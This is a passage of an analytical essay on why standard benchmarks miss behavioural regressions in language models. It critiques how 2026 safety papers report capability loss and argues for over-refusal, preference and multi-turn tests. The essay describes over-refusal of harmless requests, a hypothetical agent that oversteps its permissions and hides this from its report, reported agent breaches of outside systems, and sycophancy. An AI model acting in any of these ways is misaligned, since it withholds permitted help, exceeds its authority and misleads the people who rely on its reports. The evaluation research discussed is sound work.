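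A test that checks only whether a task got done could easily miss both problems. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug writes a fix that passes its tests, but also rewrites a database it had no permission to touch and leaves this out of its report. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) makes a similar point, that users need to know whether an agent stayed within its task and whether they can rely on its report. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) quotes a statement in which Jain also said that the new model had improved on laziness. That improvement might go together with overstepping, since a model that tries harder to finish may be less inclined to stop and ask, though OpenAI has not offered this as the cause.

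OpenAI already had tests for this kind of behavior. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has sections on obeying restrictions, deception in coding work and what the model does when its search tool is broken. If OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, it could compare the results with a recent baseline. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so by then a bad result could stop a model.

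The cancellation is real evidence that tests aimed at behavior can work, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, over the summer one of OpenAI's agents had gotten into an Australian government health portal and others had breached the AI company Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have been much readier to cancel a release than it would have been a year earlier with the same results. Second, OpenAI was already looking for these faults. A regression nobody had thought to test for, as sycophancy was for its release process in 2025, could still reach users. The reports also give no benchmark scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is unclear whether GPQA or a mathematics test would have given any warning.

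### How often developers miss regressions

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. If the April update was one of them, OpenAI had to withdraw one in five. That fraction doesn't measure how often its tests fail, because the other four updates may have had milder faults that nobody traced to them, and OpenAI may have rejected any number of candidates before launch. A flattering chatbot is also unusually easy to notice, because people can post its replies online. If an update made a model refuse harmless medical questions slightly more often, each person affected would see one unhelpful answer and have nothing to compare it with.

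Outsiders can look for such changes by testing a product repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The paper criticizes this study and others like it, including the 2023 work on GPT-4, because the researchers did not report their tests' resolution, the smallest change the tests could reliably distinguish from noise. In the 2023 work, however, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on their opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between versions, so most of the change between versions was probably real.

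Repeated testing still can't identify a cause. To do that, OpenAI would have to train two copies of GPT-4o from the same starting point, one with the thumbs-up reward and one without it, and run the same knowledge and sycophancy tests on both. Only a company with access to the model could do this, and none of these accounts includes such a comparison. If the sycophantic copy scored lower on the knowledge tests, ordinary benchmarks would have shown a sign of the problem after all. If both copies were equally sycophantic, one of the other changes would be the cause.

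## How safety papers report that nothing was lost

Few people use the models in research papers on safety methods, so user complaints seldom reveal damage. Readers have to rely on a sentence or two in the paper, usually a claim that the method preserved the model's general capabilities. How much to trust that claim depends on which tests the researchers ran and how they described the results.

### What studies of forgetting measured

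Thede and colleagues made a table of 13 earlier studies of what language models lose in further training, noting which of 14 capabilities each study measured.

| Capability | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 9 |
| Use of material in the prompt | 5 |
| Robustness, for example to other languages | 5 |
| Reasoning | 3 |
| Willingness to answer | 2 |
| Instruction following | 2 |
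| Output format | 1 |
| Style and level of detail | 0 |
| Six others, including tool use and keeping track of a conversation | 0 |

These are studies of forgetting, not safety papers, and two of them examine further pretraining, where style hardly matters. Thede and colleagues also made the table to show what their own tests add, and another team might have divided the capabilities differently. Still, a researcher would have found nothing in any of the 13 about how post-training usually affects a model's style.

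### Four safety papers from 2026

Safety papers vary more in what they test. The four below are examples and not a representative sample.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The documents made up only about 1% of the data, but the share of dilemmas in which the pretrained model chose the misaligned option fell from 45% to 9%. The drop came before post-training, but the researchers tested the model's capabilities after post-training. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tuned four models so that their refusals would depend on more of the network, making them harder for an attacker to disable. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for safety training with software that attacks a model, tries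 several ways of training it against the attacks that worked, and keeps the best result. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tried to protect a model's refusals during further fine-tuning.

| Paper | General tests | Result | Change in refusals of harmless prompts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | MMLU, IFEval and five others | Average down 2 to 4 points | No test listed | "minimal safety tax" |
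| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | MMLU and four others | MMLU from −3.15 to +0.69 points | From −4 to +2 points | "negligible effect" |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval | From −5.05 to +3.03 points | From −2.8 to +2.8 points | Capabilities "largely" preserved |
| Asif and Amiri | GSM8K, OpenOrca and ARC | GSM8K 9 to 10 points below ordinary fine-tuning | No test listed | "competitive" |

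In the first paper, Tice and colleagues understate how much the scores changed. They write that MMLU and IFEval stayed "largely consistent", which is true of IFEval, but MMLU fell from 53% to 51% with one version of their method and to 47% with the other two. Guessing would earn 25%, so the fall to 47% removes about a fifth of the model's margin over chance. PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, fell from 66% to 55% in one version, most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. The average for that version fell by only four points, partly because PopQA, a test of facts, started at 11% and had almost no room to fall.

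Some of these losses may have little to do with the method. Earlier researchers had tuned the original training data using several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. Pretraining is so expensive that Tice and colleagues could not repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance. They may be right that much better behavior is worth losing a few points, but the losses were uneven, which is not visible in the average. They list no test of whether the model refuses harmless requests, although such tests suit this kind of work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which also tries to shape a model's behavior during pretraining, reports refusals on 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest alongside MMLU.

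Dashtbani and Dmitrienko conclude that their method had a negligible effect on both general capabilities and instruction following. None of their five general tests measures instruction following, so they have no direct evidence for that part of the conclusion. They did count refusals of harmless prompts, and their comparison with an earlier defense called Deep Refusal shows that general scores can improve even when these refusals increase sharply. With Deep Refusal, the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3 8B refused rose from 5% to 48%. After the same training, its scores on two tests of common sense were higher, rising from 64.3% to 69.4% on WinoGrande and from 64.9% to 72.6% on HellaSwag.

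Before training, Zheng and colleagues set their software to reject any update that lowers either compliance with harmless requests or accuracy on IFEval by more than three points from the original model. In one run, a version of Qwen had fallen from 98% to 92% on IFEval, so the software rejected it, trained it further and accepted a later version that scored 96%. The check used only 50 prompts, so the drop was a difference of three prompts and the recovery a difference of two.

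A check this small can easily miss an increase in refusals. If the original model complied with all 50 harmless requests, an update passes with at most one refusal, so a model that refused 5% of such requests in general would pass about 28% of the time. The 50 prompts also overlap with the final tests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that those test results are not independent evidence and that single runs do not establish statistical significance. Their largest loss, five points on GPQA Diamond for the Ministral model, is ten questions out of 198 and could be noise.

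Asif and Amiri leave the most questions unanswered. They fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples, using their own method and three others. On both main models, their method scored lowest of the four on every general test. They call this performance competitive and argue that it is not catastrophic forgetting, but that is a very low bar, since catastrophic forgetting would mean a severe or near-complete collapse. They also omit the original models' scores, so readers cannot tell how much any of the methods reduced performance. It is even unclear which tests they used, because the references for OpenOrca and ARC lead to different datasets with similar names. The most serious gap is refusals of harmless requests, which a method designed to keep a model refusing could easily preserve or increase.

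### How much an unchanged score should change a reader's mind

Even if a paper reports a perfectly steady MMLU score, that score supports some conclusions much better than others. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the difference. For a reader who starts out thinking that a loss is as likely as not:

P(no loss | unchanged) = P(unchanged | no loss) / [P(unchanged | no loss) + P(unchanged | loss)]

Suppose the score stays unchanged 95% of the time when training has done no harm. That number and the others in this table are invented.

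| Possible loss | Chance of an unchanged score despite the loss | Belief that there was no such loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad loss of knowledge | 0.10 | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90% |
| A behavioral cost, such as over-refusal | 0.85 | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53% |

The same result makes the reader fairly confident that the model kept its knowledge, but barely changes their view of its behavior. The 0.85 is consistent with the warmth experiment, in which four of five models kept their MMLU scores while becoming less accurate. It would be too high for a reasoning model that writes long solutions, because the safety tax can sharply lower such a model's scores.

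A reader's conclusion also depends on what they believed before seeing the benchmark score. Someone who has seen many safety methods cause over-refusal might think a new one has only a 30% chance of avoiding it. An unchanged score would raise that to 32%.

More tests of the same kind add little evidence. Suppose five knowledge tests all came back unchanged, each with the same probability of that result as before (0.95 without a behavioral regression, 0.85 with one). Belief that there was no regression would rise to 64% if the tests were independent, which they probably aren't. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Rankings from tests with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often matched as closely as rankings from tests with the same label. The study compared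 different models and didn't track changes within one, but it suggests that five such tests provide much less than five times the evidence of one.

One test aimed at the suspected regression can provide more evidence than all five benchmarks. If an over-refusal test gives a clean result 90% of the time when there is no regression and 30% when there is, adding a clean result to the single MMLU result would raise the reader's belief that there is no regression from 53% to 77%.

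### The case for the usual tests

MMLU and GSM8K are still worth running. A program can score them at little cost, and researchers have used them for years, so readers can compare a new method with older ones. The tests also catch severe damage. One version of gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on GPQA Diamond after training against jailbreaks, and a team that measured only resistance to jailbreaks would have called that training a success. Asif and Amiri point out that a method could trivially preserve refusals by making the model unresponsive to everything, and that general tests help to rule this out. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives GSM8K about the right weight by describing its use as a "sanity-check".

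Another defense of knowledge tests is that their answers don't depend on company policy, whereas a change in refusals may be intended. If a company decided that its chatbot should not interpret blood tests, the thyroid patient would experience the intended behavior as a regression. Testing many behaviors also produces false alarms. If each of CapTrack's 52 measures had a 5% chance of showing a change that wasn't real, two or three would do so in a typical run.

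These points justify running the tests, but not concluding from the results that nothing was lost. Cost is a weak reason to leave out tests for over-refusal, because MMLU has more than 50 times as many questions as XSTest has harmless prompts. Even all of CapTrack uses only about 19,300 prompts, though some are long and some need another model to judge the answers. The argument about policy applies to requests on which reasonable developers differ, but few developers want a model to refuse to explain how to kill a Python program. Researchers can limit false alarms by choosing a few measures and declaring a margin for each in advance. A team that has run only MMLU can report the change in its model's score without claiming anything broader.

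### Tests that would support a wider claim

Over-refusal test sets such as XSTest, OKTest (300 prompts) and OR-Bench (about 80,000 automatically generated prompts) detect needless refusals that ordinary tests miss. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two jailbreak defenses produced average refusal rates below 1% on science, mathematics and programming tests, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that additional safety fine-tuning also substantially increased refusals on XSTest.

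The sets are much less useful as tests when researchers train on them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a method that used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts in training and reports results on the same prompts, though it acknowledges the overlap and includes four other sets. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained on 150 of the prompts and tested on the other 100, which is better, but the model had still been trained on very similar prompts. Such training does not guarantee a good score. Deep Refusal's training data included examples from XSTest and OR-Bench, and the model still refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

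The measured over-refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A classifier that detects harmful content will correctly label a refusal as safe, even when the model should have answered. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that such a classifier usually gave lower over-refusal rates for fine-tuned Gemma models than a search for stock refusal phrases did. But the phrase search misses replies that decline in unusual words or politely change the subject. Using more than one set of prompts also helps, because Desai and colleagues found that safety tests that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models quite differently. A model might also begin to refuse requests that don't look dangerous, so *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) adds 1,000 everyday instructions to 50 prompts from XSTest.

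Instruction-following tests can detect when a model has stopped doing what users specify, as IFEval did in the ReSI run. But they tend to use instructions that a program can check, which may be the ones least affected by training. When fine-tuning made the Llama models in CapTrack worse at following instructions, they got barely worse at following simple ones about punctuation, capital letters or the language of the reply. A test made up mostly of such instructions would therefore understate the loss. These tests can also miss changes in tone, because a model can follow every instruction while sounding cold or flattering.

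Blind preference comparisons are better suited to tone. A judge reads two replies to the same request, one from before training and one from after, without knowing which is which. The judge can notice padding, coldness or a missing warning even if nobody thought to test for them. *TERM* (2026) uses AlpacaEval, which compares replies to open-ended instructions in pairs, alongside XSTest, OKTest and GSM8K. Comparisons can also be informative on questions that models no longer get wrong. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), pairwise judgments of correct answers helped predict how capable the models were, though the advantage over the baseline shrank under stricter definitions of a saturated question.

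Judges can reward the fault. ChatGPT users liked the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test, and GPT-4o preferred the replies of a model that was much worse at mathematics. A preference score therefore needs a separate check of accuracy. Model judges can also decline to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another declined none of them. If a judge declines mainly on sensitive topics, safety researchers will lack the verdicts they most need. Model judges can still be useful. Thede and colleagues compared ten of them on CapTrack's measures and found that their estimates of how much a model had changed typically differed by only about one percentage point.

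Length and format statistics are the easiest checks to run, because a program can count words, bullet points and replies that other software cannot parse. In CapTrack, supervised fine-tuning made some models' replies shorter and more uniform in length, so simple and complicated questions would tend to get similar amounts of text. The Llama models also became 9.2% worse at giving answers in a required format, the kind of fault that broke GPT-4's code in 2023. A change in length may be good or bad, so length statistics are most useful as a reason to read some of the replies.

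Multi-turn tests detect when a model loses track of a conversation or abandons something it agreed to earlier. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, scores on these tests fell by 16.6% for the Llama models and 10.2% for the Gemma models, and preference optimization recovered only part of the loss. Some safety papers already include such a test. *Fail-Closed Alignment* uses MT-Bench, and so does *HARC* (2026), along with MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval, a programming test and a set for over-refusal. But MT-Bench has only two turns, and its second question is fixed in advance, so the user never objects to a particular answer. To find out whether safety tuning has made a model give in under pressure, researchers would need a simulated user who persistently disagrees with correct answers. That takes more compute, and the simulated user can make mistakes. Desai and colleagues left multi-turn tests out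 of their 56 benchmarks to save compute.
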